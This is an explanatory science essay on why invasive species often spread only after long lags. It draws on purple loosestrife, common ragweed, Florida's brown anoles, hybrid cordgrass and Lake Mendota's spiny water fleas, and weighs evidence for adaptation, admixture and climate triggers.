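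At first, purple loosestrife grew mainly near the coast. Thompson and colleagues mapped 30 sites dating from 1880 or earlier, and nearly half were on or near waste ground beside estuaries. *Lythrum salicaria*, Munger's 2002 review for the US Forest Service, reports that the plant moved inland along canals, rivers and the Great Lakes. By the late 1800s it had reached Manitoba.

The lag was therefore more in numbers than in range. Thompson and colleagues report few problems until the 1930s, when loosestrife became aggressive in floodplain pastures along the St Lawrence River. It spread into central and northern Ontario after the 1940s. Once established, it could transform a wetland quickly, as at the Montezuma wildlife refuge in central New York, where it displaced the native plants around one pool between 1968 and 1978.

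Purple loosestrife's lag phase lasted about a century, counted from the 1830s. Lavoie (2009), in *Should we care about purple loosestrife*, gives about 150 years, but that is how long the public was indifferent to the plant, which may already have been increasing during that time. Evidence for the early history comes from herbarium labels, field notes and published reports rather than counts of plants, so nobody can say how sharply population growth changed in the 1930s.

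### Northern and southern plants in the same gardens

A loosestrife plant that flowers early is still small and makes fewer seeds. One that flowers late has had time to grow, but in a short season it may still be in flower when pollinators are scarce and frost arrives. The best time to flower therefore depends on the length of the growing season.

*Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* (2026) notes that purple loosestrife's flowering time changes with latitude in both Europe and North America, even when plants from different places grow side by side. Since these plants share the same weather and soil, the difference must be largely genetic. Montague, Barrett and Eckert (2008), in *Re-establishment of clinal variation in flowering time among introduced populations*, described how this gradient formed again after the plant was introduced to North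 America.

To find out how much the difference matters, Colautti and Barrett grew northern and southern plants together in three gardens about 1,000 kilometres apart from end to end. The gardens were in northern Virginia, near Newmarket in southern Ontario, and at Timmins in northern Ontario. The seeds came from six wild populations:

- **South:** Easton, Maryland, and Princeton, New Jersey.
- **Middle:** the eastern edge of Lake Ontario in New York, and the southern edge of Algonquin Park in Ontario.
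- **North:** Echo Bay and Timmins, Ontario.

They used seeds from 17 mother plants in each population and planted the seedlings half a metre apart in 2007, through holes in weed-control fabric. They estimated each plant's total fruit production up to 2010 from the weight of its fruiting stems.

Northern and southern plants each did best in the garden in their own region. *Natural selection enables purple loosestrife to invade northern Ontario* (University of Toronto, 2013) reports that northern plants had evolved to flower about three weeks earlier, which raised their seed production in the north more than thirtyfold. In the south, where the invasion began, early flowering cut reproduction to about a third, according to the abstract published with the study's data. Colautti and Barrett found that the northern gain from adaptation was at least as large as the benefit invasive loosestrife gets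 from leaving its natural enemies behind in Europe.

They modelled seed production at each site with a bell-shaped curve:

W = W₀ · exp(−(z − θ)² / 2σ²).

Here z combines a plant's flowering time and size in one number, θ is the best value at that site, and W₀ is the seed production of a plant with that value. The width of the curve, σ, measures how much a plant can differ from the best value before its seed production falls steeply. A plant one σ away produces 61% of the maximum, and one two σ away produces 14%. If flowering time and size account for the whole thirtyfold difference, southern plants in the north are about 2.6σ from the best value.

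Closing half of that gap would raise seed production from 3% to 43% of the maximum, so a population that has only partly adapted can already produce many seeds.

Colautti and Barrett give several reasons to doubt that the northern plants flowered early from the start. This could have happened if ships had carried northern European seeds to Ontario and southern European seeds to Maryland, but genetic markers group the North American plants together instead of matching each region to a different part of Europe. Flowering time also changes gradually with latitude, whereas separate introductions should have produced distinct clusters. Finally, historical records show the plant moving north from older populations near the coast.

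### What the gardens leave open

The experiment is strong evidence that adaptation helped loosestrife flourish in northern Ontario. It is much weaker evidence about the lag, because the northern populations date from after the 1940s, when the plant was already a pest along the St Lawrence. Earlier adaptation to the somewhat shorter seasons there might have set off the expansion, but testing that would require plants from before the 1930s, and the experiment used only seeds from modern populations.

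Higher seed production doesn't always mean faster spread. Munger cites estimates of just over 100,000 seeds for a young plant with a single stem and more than 2.5 million for a large old one. Even a thirtieth of the lower estimate is more than 3,000 seeds. Whether a population could persist on that many depends on how many seedlings survive among other plants. The researchers did not test this in the gardens because they planted seedlings in cleared ground. Poorly adapted plants might still have spread north, but more slowly.

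Changes in the landscape could also have ended the lag. Many of the canals were open by 1849, so they don't by themselves explain a change in the 1930s. But Munger links the plant's spread in the dry West to irrigation. The USDA NRCS, the US government's soil conservation agency, lists highways, disturbance and nutrients among the possible causes. Crossing with a native loosestrife is a less likely cause, according to *Morphology and genetics of Lythrum salicaria from latitudinal gradients* (2019).

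### Waiting for a helpful mutation

Adaptation could in principle cause a very long lag if a small population had to wait for a new mutation. A study of fruit flies, *Tandem duplications and the limits of natural selection* (2014), uses a standard formula for the average wait in generations:

T = 1 / (4Nμs).

N is the number of breeding individuals, μ is the chance per generation that one copy of a gene acquires a helpful mutation, and s is the advantage the mutation gives its carriers. Most plants and animals have two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies and produces 2Nμ helpful mutations per generation.

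Most new helpful mutations soon disappear, because the first carrier may die young or happen not to pass the mutation on. The chance that one survives this period is only about 2s, according to *The pattern of genetic hitchhiking under recurrent mutation* (2008). Multiplying 2Nμ by 2s gives 4Nμs lasting mutations per generation, so the average wait for one is 1/(4Nμs) generations.

With μ = 0.00001 and s = 0.05, one helpful mutation in ten survives. The table shows the wait for three population sizes.

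| Breeding individuals | A helpful mutation appears | One becomes established |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | every 100 generations | every 1,000 generations |
| 5,000 | every 10 generations | every 100 generations |
| 50,000 | every generation | every 10 generations |

These waits put numbers on the feedback that Crooks and Soulé expected between small populations and poor adaptation.

The wait for a lasting mutation varies widely around the average. A population of 500 has about a 10% chance of acquiring one within 100 generations. That chance doesn't rise with the time already passed, as is also true of the transfer of microbes between species.

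A mutation still has to spread after it becomes established. If the ratio of its copies to those of the alternative grows by 5% per generation, it takes roughly 200 generations to go from a single copy to half of all copies in a population of 50,000. In that case, the ten-generation wait is a small part of the total time.

The assumed mutation rate of 0.00001 is also high for any single change. The journal version of the fruit fly study estimates that a given gene is duplicated about once in a billion copies per generation in *Drosophila yakuba*. If only one such duplication would help, the wait would be about 85,000 generations even in a population of 50,000 flies. The assumed rate makes sense for a trait such as flowering time, which many different mutations can alter.

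Loosestrife can set seed in its first year but often lives much longer, so a century spans at most 100 generations and probably far fewer. A population of 500 would be unlikely to acquire a lasting mutation in that time. The wait for a new mutation could therefore more easily explain a lag that never seems to end than one that ends after a century.

### Variation that arrives with the founders

A population can adapt much sooner if the useful variant is already present. Suppose 5% of the gene copies among 500 plants, or 50 copies, carry it. If each has a 10% chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants, the chance that all 50 fail is only about 0.5%. The variant makes up half of all copies after about 60 generations if its advantage is 5%, or after about seven if its advantage is 50%, which is plausible where selection is as strong as in the Timmins garden.

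Loosestrife probably had plenty of genetic variation from the beginning. Thompson and colleagues describe repeated arrivals from climates ranging from cool and moist to warm and dry. Between 1835 and 1841, the United States imported more than nine million pounds a year of raw wool, which can carry seeds, from countries including Germany, Spain and Turkey. Repeated arrivals also allowed genetic admixture. A long wait for a single mutation is therefore unlikely to explain loosestrife's lag.

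Existing variation isn't always enough for a population to adapt fully. *Chromosomal rearrangements and transposable elements in locally adapted island Drosophila* (2021) found evidence that fruit flies that had colonised an island adapted in two waves, with variants from the founders spreading first and new mutations later. The founders' variants alone could not bring the flies to the best state for the new habitat.

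*Scaling the fitness effects of mutations* (2025) makes a similar case for new mutations in thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study. Based on its field trials, mutation alone would have needed roughly 4,500 to 8,500 generations to produce the differences among six natural strains. Yet new mutations were helpful often enough that, according to the study, they should contribute to rapid local adaptation. They may matter more for how far an invader adapts than for when it starts to spread.

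Some species need no further adaptation. Nota, Bertolino and colleagues point out in *Adaptation to Bioinvasions* that invaders tend to come from places that resemble their new home, so much of the adaptation may have happened before they left.

### Spread first, adaptation afterwards

Adaptation might also result from the expansion. Early flowering is an advantage only where summers are short, so natural selection can't favour it strongly until some plants have reached such places. Spread also increases the population, which then produces more mutations and loses fewer useful variants by chance. A century later, plants in the expanded range will look well adapted to it whether adaptation or expansion came first.

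In *Evidence for continent-wide convergent evolution and stasis* (2022), Wu and Colautti examined 3,429 loosestrife specimens, collected between 1866 and 2016, to reconstruct the order of events. A flower spike develops from the bottom up, so a pressed plant can have fruits at the base, flowers above them and buds at the tip. Wu and Colautti scored each specimen from 0 (all buds) to 1 (all fruits).

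Plants develop faster in warm weather whatever their genes, so researchers used records from 6,303 weather stations to estimate how much warmth each specimen had received before it was collected. They compared each specimen's developmental score with the stage expected after that much warmth. Recent specimens showed a gradient with latitude similar to the one in the three gardens, which suggests that the correction works reasonably well.

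In the Midwest, where loosestrife became established around 1900, the gradient is clear in recent specimens but less clear in older ones. On the West Coast, which the plant reached in the 1920s, the gradient is still weaker. In both regions, the plants became established first and better matched to the local seasons over the following decades. This supports the view that adaptation followed spread, though adaptation may well have helped the plants spread further.

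The gradient in flowering time on the East Coast, which Wu and Colautti define to include the lower St Lawrence, has been fairly stable since the earliest specimens. There is therefore no sign that flowering time changed rapidly just before the plant became a problem there in the 1930s. However, early specimens are scarce, and the plants could have changed in some other way that mattered more.

Wu and Colautti found that, across the continent, adaptation slowed about 100 years after the plant reached a place. Queen's University's *Rapid evolution has limits, and knowing this can help with conservation* (2022) describes this as a sudden stall, but the data are too coarse to show whether it was sudden, because Wu and Colautti grouped the specimens into six age classes, most of them 30 years wide. Populations more than 120 years old are also mostly in the East, where the gradient hardly changed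 throughout the record, so some of the apparent slowdown may be a difference between regions.

Herbarium specimens from Britain give little support to the idea that invasive plants begin to change only after a long delay. *In the beginning* (Flores-Moreno, Garcia-Trevino and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements of leaf size, leaf shape and height in American willowherb, Oxford ragwort and common field speedwell over about 200 years. Straight lines fitted the first century of change better than exponential curves, which would have indicated that evolution started slowly and then accelerated. All three species were still changing in at least one trait after more than 100 years. Flores-Moreno and colleagues suggest that selection is strongest at the start, when a plant is least suited to its new environment.

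Steady change could still end a lag if it gradually brought a population to the point where births exceed deaths. A pressed plant's form reflects its growing conditions as well as its genes. *Rapid morphological change in UK populations of Impatiens glandulifera* (2024) found that Himalayan balsam in Britain has changed since 1865, with smaller leaves, longer flowers and fewer pores per unit of leaf area. Many plants make fewer pores when the air contains more carbon dioxide, so the drop in pores may not require evolution.

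Old DNA avoids this problem. *Uncovering the genomic basis of an extraordinary plant invasion* (2022) analysed 655 genomes of common ragweed, a North American annual that now grows across much of Europe. Nearly half came from herbarium specimens collected between 1830 and 1973. The genetic make-up of European populations changed greatly over time, while American populations did not change as much, and several genetic groups occur only in modern Europe. European populations also showed signs of recent natural selection.

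Ragweed's flowering changed too. In 985 images of European specimens, *Large haploblocks underlie rapid adaptation in the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* (2023) found that recent plants from the north were more likely to be in flower than older ones. The study links ragweed's rapid adaptation to haploblocks, long stretches of DNA that plants tend to inherit as a unit. Battlay, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Parallel Adaptation in Distinct Invasions of Ambrosia Artemisiifolia*, found that such large structural variants drove similar adaptation in separate invasions. The same variants are unlikely to have arisen anew each time, so the founders probably brought them from North America, which would have let ragweed adapt without new mutations.

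These studies show that ragweed evolved in Europe, but not that evolution made it spread. It had been there since at least the mid-1800s, and *Parallel flowering time clines in native and introduced ragweed populations* (2020) reports that seed arrivals rose sharply in the mid-twentieth century, when ragweed contaminated grain shipped from the Americas. These shipments came from different areas and produced two centres of invasion, one in western and one in eastern Europe. The shipments could have increased ragweed's numbers and changed its genetic make-up at the same time, without adaptation.

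## The brown anole in Florida and the mixing of separate introductions

Founders from different places, like those of ragweed in Europe, can bring different genetic variants, which combine when their descendants interbreed (genetic admixture). The brown anole (*Anolis sagrei*), a small Caribbean lizard, is one of the best-known examples. It had reached the Florida Keys by 1887 but began to spread on the mainland only in the 1940s. Florida's brown anoles descend from populations that had long been separate, and by one measure, genetic variation within their populations is about twice that within native populations. It is much less certain whether this mixing ended the lag.

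### From Key West to the mainland

Cargo ships from the Caribbean probably carried the first brown anoles to Key West. Meshaka (2011) dates the first record from the Keys to 1887. A lag of several decades followed before the lizards started spreading on the mainland, according to WashU's *Biology study traces genes, shows lizard migration started in Florida*. By the early 2000s they lived in every county of the peninsula (Johnson, Reyes and colleagues, *Florida's Introduced Reptiles*, 2021). The lizards hide in garden plants, vehicles and canoes, and their eggs can travel in potted plants, so people often start new colonies far from the old ones.

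Slow breeding can't explain a lag of five decades. Brown anoles mature within a year, and females lay an egg every four to six days in the breeding season. Even if a population only doubled each year, ten lizards would become 10,000 in about ten years.

The lizards may not have been rare during the lag. Meshaka lists a 1940 report, which includes records from Key West, among those that found them very abundant. This suggests that the lag was in the lizards' range rather than their numbers, and that their main difficulty was getting off the islands.

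According to WashU, the brown anole's spread on the mainland most likely began with separate introductions. If so, part of the lag was just the time between one shipment reaching the Keys and another reaching the mainland.

### Tracing the lizards by their DNA

*Genetic Variation Increases During Biological Invasion by a Cuban Lizard* (Kolbe 2004) traced the origins of Florida's brown anoles by comparing a short stretch of DNA from more than 600 lizards from Florida and the species' native range. Native populations have been apart for so long that each region has its own group of sequences, so a Florida lizard's sequence shows where some of its ancestors lived. The Florida sequences came from at least eight source populations in Cuba, the Bahamas and Belize.

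Biologists often describe the brown anole's arrival in Florida as at least eight introductions, but the number of introductions can differ from the number of sources. *Multiple Sources, Admixture, and Genetic Variation in Introduced Anolis Lizard Populations* (Kolbe, Glor and colleagues, 2007) discusses a related lizard, *Anolis cybotes*, with one documented release in Florida, in 1967. Its DNA points to two sources, both in the same part of Haiti, so somebody may have collected lizards at several places on a single trip. Conversely, repeated shipments from one place look like a single source. The brown anole's sources are so far apart that several separate shipments seem likely.

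Kolbe and colleagues also found that the sequences of two lizards from the same population differ by an average of 3.5% in Florida and 1.7% in the native range. Mixing produced this increase by bringing together existing variation. In Cuba, about 20% of the variation lies within populations rather than between them. Around Miami, more than 99% does, because lizards with ancestors from western Cuba and from the Bahamas now live side by side.

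These sequences came from mitochondria, which offspring inherit only from their mothers. The sequences show that females from several places contributed to a population, but not that their descendants interbred. *Admixture determines genetic diversity and population differentiation in the biological invasion* (2008) tested for interbreeding with microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA. The results supported interbreeding, and populations with more sources were more genetically diverse.

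Bock, Baeckens and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in selection pressure can facilitate hybridization during biological invasion*, examined markers across the whole genome in 824 lizards. All 34 introduced populations, most of them in Florida, had mixed ancestry. Of 134 native lizards, only one was clearly a hybrid between the main lineages, although some of these lineages live next to each other in Cuba.

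If one lineage were better suited to Florida, its share of the ancestry should rise over time. Bock and colleagues compared lizards caught at the same six Florida sites in 2003 and 2018 and found that the shares had not changed. Over those 15 or so generations, an ancestry with a 5% advantage per generation would have grown from half of the total to about two thirds, so a large advantage seems unlikely. Selection could still have favoured one ancestry before 2003, or favoured a few genes without much effect on the overall shares.

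Part of the brown anole's X chromosome affects leg length, and the best leg length depends on the width of the branches and trunks the lizard runs on. This part of the chromosome often shows signs of selection in native populations but rarely does in Florida. Leg length also showed no relationship with perch width across 30 populations in Florida and southern Georgia.

Bock and colleagues suggest that selection helps keep the lineages apart in the native range because hybrids there are poorly adapted. Weaker selection in Florida would then have allowed hybrids to survive. If they are right, the new environment allowed the lineages to mix, and this mixing may have done little to enable the invasion.

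### How mixing could end a lag

Admixture can help a population by masking harmful gene variants. Many of these variants are recessive and do damage only when an individual inherits two copies. In a population with few founders, a harmful variant can completely replace the healthy one by chance. Another population will usually have lost the healthy variants of different genes, so the offspring of a cross get at least one working copy of each gene. The resulting gain in vigour is called heterosis.

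Suppose two lizard colonies are the same size. Every lizard has two copies of each of five harmful genes, and the five are different in each colony. Each gene reduces the number of surviving young by 4%, and a lizard unaffected by these genes would leave an average of 1.2 surviving young. The table shows what happens if the colonies meet and breed at random.

| Lizards | Share of full reproduction | Surviving young per lizard |
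|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% | 0.98 |
| Offspring of a cross between the colonies | 100% | 1.20 |
| Next generation | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% | 1.09 |

The unmixed colonies shrink by about 2% per generation, while the mixed population grows by about 9% once the initial boost has faded. Mixing could therefore end a lag in a population that was barely replacing itself. About half of the initial boost disappears in the generation after the cross, because a quarter of the young inherit two harmful copies of any given gene. After that, selection can slowly remove the harmful versions.

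Bock and colleagues found a smaller proportion of probably harmful mutations in introduced brown anoles than in native ones. But the introduced lizards they studied were modern ones of mixed ancestry, so the finding can't show how many harmful mutations held back the first colonies.

Mixing also increases the variation available to natural selection. Under the same selection, doubling the heritable variation in a trait doubles how fast the trait changes. The population can also adapt before new mutations arise. However, the doubled variation in Florida was in mitochondrial DNA, which Kolbe and colleagues used only to trace ancestry. They did not measure variation in traits that affect survival.

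Finally, mixing can produce new combinations of genes. Suppose cold tolerance depends on four genes, and one source population has the helpful versions of two while another has those of the other two. No unmixed lizard has all four. Two generations after the populations first cross, about one lizard in 256 has two helpful copies of every gene, and selection can then make this combination common.

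The same reshuffling can break up gene combinations that worked well. When mixed offspring do worse for this or a similar reason, biologists call it outbreeding depression. The leg-length genes show how much a gene's effect can depend on the rest of the genome. Among lizards of mainly western Cuban ancestry, the X chromosome variant explained 13% of the variation in hind-leg length, but among heavily mixed lizards it explained less than 1%. Such a change could be a serious handicap where leg length matters for survival, but may matter little in Florida.

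### Other explanations for the anole's spread

A species that arrives many times also has more individuals and more places to start from. Suppose each shipment has a 10% chance of founding a colony that can spread, whatever its genes. The chance that at least one of eight shipments succeeds is then 57%. So successful invaders would often have mixed ancestry even if mixing made no difference to their success. Extra arrivals can also help a population overcome the difficulties of growing at low density.

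Kolbe and colleagues studied all eight anole species that people had introduced to Florida, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the average difference between the DNA sequences of two lizards from the same population.

| Species | Range in Florida | Sources | Native range | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown anole | widespread | 8 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Bark anole | widespread | 4 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
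| Knight anole | widespread | 2 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| *A. cybotes* | few sites | 2 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Cuban green anole | few sites | 2 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Crested anole | few sites | 2 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican giant anole | one site | 2 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| *A. chlorocyanus* | few sites | 1 | 0.7% | 0.4% |

All three widespread species varied more genetically in Florida than in their native range, but only two of the five local ones did. One of those two, the Cuban green anole, is a doubtful case because its figure includes DNA from Florida's native green anole. The pattern fits the idea that mixing helps a species spread, but spread can also bring separate colonies into contact. Sampling may also have contributed, since the researchers found more sources in species for which they had sampled more populations. *A. cybotes* shows that mixing doesn't guarantee rapid spread, though the species may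 not have arrived until 1967.

The comparison also leaves out failed introductions. If many mixed colonies died out, studying only the survivors would make mixing seem more beneficial than it was. Kolbe and colleagues say that without data on failures they could not test whether genetic variation is associated with success.

Better evidence would be whether the mixing came before the spread. Kolbe found more genetic variation in Florida's recent brown anole populations than in its older ones. This suggests that lizards from different sources kept meeting and mixing as the species spread, so much of the mixing may have been a result of the expansion. But the older populations may once have been more diverse, since Bock and colleagues found that variation fell between 2003 and 2018 at the sites they revisited, mostly through the loss of rare variants. DNA from museum specimens collected in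 the 1930s and 1940s could show whether the first mainland populations were already mixed.

Bock and colleagues think the evidence suggests that mixing contributed to the invasion, but say that nobody has definitively established this. They argue that if mixing were only a by-product of repeated introductions, some populations should be mixed and others not, whereas all of them are mixed. This argument seems weak, because if people accidentally carried lizards from mixed Florida populations to new places, the new colonies would be mixed from the start, whether or not mixing helped them.

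Brown anoles can also establish and adapt without a mix of sources. In a field experiment, researchers founded populations on seven small islands in the Bahamas with male–female pairs from one larger island. All seven populations evolved shorter hind legs, as the researchers had predicted from the islands' narrow vegetation. However, small islands within the native range are an easier test than Florida.

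### Crosses between populations

Breeding experiments can separate the effect of mixing from that of the number of arrivals. Researchers cross individuals from different populations and raise the offspring under the same conditions as unmixed offspring. The unmixed offspring must also have unrelated parents, as *Investigating the genetic load of an emblematic invasive species* emphasises. Otherwise researchers would mistake the benefit of avoiding inbreeding for a benefit of mixing.

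Hahn and Rieseberg (2016), in *Genetic admixture and heterosis may enhance the invasiveness of common ragweed*, made such crosses with native and introduced ragweed. They grew the offspring in ordinary conditions and under drought, competition or simulated herbivore damage. The results ranged from strong heterosis to weak outbreeding depression. The strong gains may overstate the lasting benefit, because heterosis is usually greatest in first-generation offspring like these.

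*Effects of admixture in native and invasive populations of Lythrum salicaria* reports heterosis in both native and North American purple loosestrife. It had predicted heterosis only in the native plants, because the North American ones had presumably already mixed. In North America, however, crosses produced more vigorous offspring only when one parent came from the eastern invasion route and the other from the western one.

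They infer that plants in the East and Midwest had already mixed, so further crossing there brought no benefit. This is plausible because loosestrife arrived many times, but the same result would appear if these plants had never carried enough harmful genes for crossing to help. The result also doesn't show that earlier mixing ended loosestrife's lag. It does suggest that keeping the eastern and western invasions apart could prevent a further increase in vigour.

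In other species, mixing seems to have had little effect. *Investigating the genetic load of an emblematic invasive species* concludes that mixing alone is unlikely to have contributed significantly to the success of the harlequin ladybird, an Asian beetle that has invaded several continents. *No Clear Effect of Admixture between Two European Invading Outbreaks* found no clear effect where two separate European outbreaks of the western corn rootworm, a maize pest, had met.

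The benefit of mixing depends on which populations meet and what each lacks. A colony weakened by inbreeding may gain a great deal, while a healthy one may gain nothing or become less adapted to local conditions.

### Hybrids between species and the origin of common cordgrass

In 2000 the plant biologists Norman Ellstrand and Kristina Schierenbeck proposed that hybridisation, between species or between separate populations of one species, can stimulate the evolution of invasiveness. According to Bock and colleagues, they discussed 28 species in which hybridisation came before invasive spread, all of them in disturbed habitats. Because the hybridisation came first, it can't have been a result of the spread. But a list of successful hybrids can't show how often hybrids fail, and disturbance may have helped these plants regardless of their ancestry.

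Later work partly supports the idea. Bock and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis in which Hovick and Whitney combined many studies and found that invasive hybrids are often larger and produce more offspring than their parents. But Bock and colleagues also write that few studies connect hybridisation directly to invasive spread, so nobody knows how often it causes an invasion rather than merely accompanying repeated arrivals.

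The genetic change clearly mattered in common cordgrass (*Spartina anglica*). In the nineteenth century, smooth cordgrass, the American species that later invaded Willapa Bay, grew beside the native small cordgrass in Southampton Water, on the south coast of England. The two species crossed, and botanists first collected the hybrid in 1870 at Hythe.

The hybrid was sterile. Each parent species has about 60 chromosomes, and the hybrid received about 30 from each. A plant's chromosomes have to pair up to make working pollen and eggs, but the two sets were too different to pair properly. The hybrid could spread only through its underground stems or from broken pieces that took root.

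Around 1890 a fertile form appeared, in which the chromosomes had doubled to about 120. Every chromosome now had a matching partner, so the plant could make seeds. This new species spread along the coast far more successfully than either parent.

Chromosome doubling also kept the hybrid combination together. In the example of the two lizard colonies, half of the gain from masking harmful genes disappeared after one generation because some young inherited two harmful copies. In the doubled cordgrass, chromosomes from each parent species normally pair with their own duplicates, so each seed receives a full set from both species. The benefit of having working copies from either species can therefore last for many generations.

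The cordgrass gives much stronger evidence of a genetic trigger than the anole because the obstacle to its spread is known. The hybrid couldn't set seed until its chromosomes doubled, which produced a new, fertile species. Nobody has shown that brown anoles in Florida lacked anything they needed to spread before the separately introduced populations mixed. Genetics explains only part of the cordgrass's expansion, however, because people also planted it widely to stabilise mudflats and reclaim land.

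## The spiny water flea that went undetected in Lake Mendota

An invasive species can go unnoticed throughout its lag phase. The spiny water flea (*Bythotrephes*), a predatory crustacean about a centimetre long with a barbed tail, seems to have lived in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, for at least a decade before students found it in September 2009. Researchers had missed it despite sampling the lake's plankton every two weeks in the ice-free season since 1976. *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly* (Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden, 2016) attributes the sudden outbreak to an unusually cold summer.

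The spiny water flea was certainly in the lake a year before the students found it. The evidence for a longer lag comes from spines in the lake mud. Work on other lakes cast doubt on such evidence in 2021, but a 2026 study in Ontario made it more believable.

### From a class trip to stored samples

*What Lies Beneath*, from the UW–Madison Center for Limnology, describes thousands of spiny water fleas in each of the students' hauls. That autumn, the density reached 300 per cubic metre, or about 150 billion animals in a lake of 500 million cubic metres. Earlier classes had made the same trip at about the same time each year, with the same nets, and had never caught one. So the researchers assumed at first that the species had just arrived.

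By the time the students went out, the monitoring programme had already collected spiny water fleas in its sample from 21 July 2009, but it had not reported any. It also stored half of its plankton samples without counting them. Walsh and colleagues searched all the stored samples from 2003 to 2008, as well as the September to December samples from 1997 to 2002. They found two spiny water fleas, both in a sample from October 2008.

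To look further back, they drilled a mud core from the deepest part of the lake in March 2015. Tail spines preserve well in mud, and the decay of radioactive lead gives the age of each layer. Layers going back to 1994 (± 5 years) held small numbers of spines, and the number rose sharply in the layer they dated to 2009 (± 4 years).

### A cold summer and a bank of eggs

Spiny water fleas mostly reproduce by cloning, which lets them multiply quickly. Sometimes they produce males, mate and lay resting eggs, which sink into the mud and can hatch up to three years later. The young develop fastest at about 25°C and much more slowly in warmer water. Lake Mendota passes 25°C in most summers, and the animals can't escape into the cool depths because by mid-July the water below about ten metres has almost no oxygen.

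July 2009 was the coldest in Madison since at least 1895, with an average air temperature of 18.7°C instead of the usual 21.9°C. The lake's surface water never passed 25°C. That had also happened in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2004 without an outbreak. But in 2009 the lake bottom reached 4°C, the temperature that starts hatching, around 1 March, about a month or more earlier than in the other four years. The water fleas therefore had both a long season and a mild summer.

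Walsh and colleagues built a model to test whether these conditions could explain the outbreak. It follows three life stages in the water and the eggs in the mud. Water temperature determines when the eggs hatch and how fast the animals develop, reproduce and die. Given the lake's actual temperatures, the simulated bank of eggs grew about fourteenfold in 2009 and changed little in other years. Over the whole simulation, each day of earlier hatching added about 8 percentage points to the egg bank's yearly growth, and each day above 25°C subtracted about 14.

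The eggs also kept numbers high when warm summers returned, including the hottest July on record in 2012. In the model, a cold year adds many more eggs than an equally unusual warm year removes. An egg bank that grew fourteenfold and then lost a third of its eggs every year would still be about four times its original size after three years. Walsh and colleagues estimate that the population would fall back below the detection threshold only after three or four very warm years in a row. A single summer may have been enough to start the increase in Lake Mendota, whereas the barnacles at Sylt increased during a long run of milder years.

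The model shows that a small population could have survived and then exploded, but not that there was one, because Walsh and colleagues started the simulation with eggs already in the mud in 1999. They also give two different figures for the July temperature above which the egg bank shrinks, 22°C and 20.5°C. July averaged 21.9°C, so a small population would stay roughly stable if the threshold is 22°C. If it is 20.5°C, the population would decline in most years and might need new arrivals to last.

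A further problem is that the model explains the timing of the outbreak better than its size. The model doesn't include crowding, so in the same weather, fourteen times as many eggs produce fourteen times as many animals. If an ordinary autumn after 2009 brought 100 animals per cubic metre, a similar autumn before 2009 should have brought about seven, which is ten times the density at which Walsh and colleagues expect nets to find the animal.

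Walsh and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The model predicts large numbers in early summer that nobody observed, and in 2012 the animal was almost absent until October. Temperature also affects the fish that eat spiny water fleas. White bass, for example, feed most at 28°C, so the cold summer may have helped the water fleas partly by reducing the fish's appetite. Spiny water fleas may also have kept arriving from Lake Michigan, about 120 kilometres away, or from undiscovered populations nearby. In that case, the old spines could have come from several failed introductions.

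*Characterizing Spiny Water Flea Impacts Using Sediment Records*, from the University of Minnesota's aquatic invasive species centre (MAISRC), describes remains from about 2001 in a Minnesota lake where nobody has ever caught the animal. The remains may come from an invasion that failed.

### How old the spines are

Walsh and colleagues took their core more than five years after the outbreak, when the upper mud was full of spines. Burrowing animals or the coring tube could have dragged a few of them down into older layers.

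In *Early presence of Bythotrephes cederströmii*, DeWeese, Favot and colleagues (2021) studied four lakes in Minnesota and Ontario. They found spiny water flea remains in sediment layers from the early 1900s, and in one lake from before 1650, although biologists believed that the animal had reached North America around 1980. Extensive net sampling from 1978 to 2003 had caught none in Lake Kabetogama, Minnesota. DeWeese and colleagues considered this statistically unlikely if the animal had been as common as they inferred from the remains.

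DeWeese and colleagues then searched older cores taken from Kabetogama in 2001 and 2005, before anyone had caught the animal there. They found no remains. If the early spines in the newer cores were genuine, the older cores should have held some too. But the team had only about ten grams of dry mud from these older cores, so they could easily have missed a sparse population.

The researchers measured mixing by looking for beryllium-7, a radioactive isotope that settles from the air and has a half-life of 53 days. Any found deep in the mud must have moved there recently. They detected it only in the top two or three centimetres. Mixing to that depth could make a spine look about 4 years too old in Kabetogama and up to 20 years too old in Lake Mille Lacs, where mud builds up more slowly, but it can't explain an error of a century. In Lake Mendota, however, only 15 years separate the oldest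 spines from the outbreak, so even moderate mixing could matter.

In September 2026, Kontou, Ascough and colleagues published a more direct test, *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America*. They found the animal's spines in seven Ontario lakes, in sediment layers that go back to at least the late nineteenth century. They found none in four nearby lakes where nobody had ever caught the animal. In Leech Lake, Ontario, they also found its DNA in mud from between about 1867 and 1905.

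The researchers then radiocarbon-dated the spines themselves. From the 1950s, nuclear weapons tests raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and living things absorbed it. The oldest batch of spines from Leech Lake had slightly less carbon-14 than the pre-test standard, so they must have formed by 1954. All the younger batches had more than the standard. If many recent spines had slipped down into the old layer, they would have raised its carbon-14.

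Old carbon from rocks can make freshwater animals seem older in radiocarbon dating than they are, but the rocks around Leech Lake contain little of it. The main weakness is that the radiocarbon evidence for an early presence comes from one batch of spines in one lake. It also shows only that the animal was there by the 1950s, so the nineteenth-century date still depends on the DNA and the ages of the layers.

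Kontou and colleagues showed that spiny water fleas can live in a lake for decades before anyone nets one, which makes a 15-year lag in Lake Mendota easier to believe, although they did not re-date the Mendota core. Their data also give some support to the idea that cold can trigger a surge in numbers. Reports of the animal in North America began to rise steeply around 1992, when their study region had its coldest summer between 1878 and 2020. Better monitoring could have produced more reports, but the density of spines in the mud also rose in the same period. In Lake Maggiore in Italy, however, the animal became common as growing seasons grew warmer and longer.

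The spiny water flea may not be an introduced species in North America. Kontou and colleagues suggest that it could have colonised the continent naturally after the last ice age, or survived the ice there. If so, the outbreak in Lake Mendota might not have followed an introduction by people, but it would still need an explanation.

### What "not found" meant

Walsh and colleagues put the detection threshold at 0.7 animals per cubic metre. Lake Mendota covers 39.6 square kilometres, so its top ten metres hold 396 million cubic metres of water. A population spread evenly through that water at the threshold density would number about 280 million.

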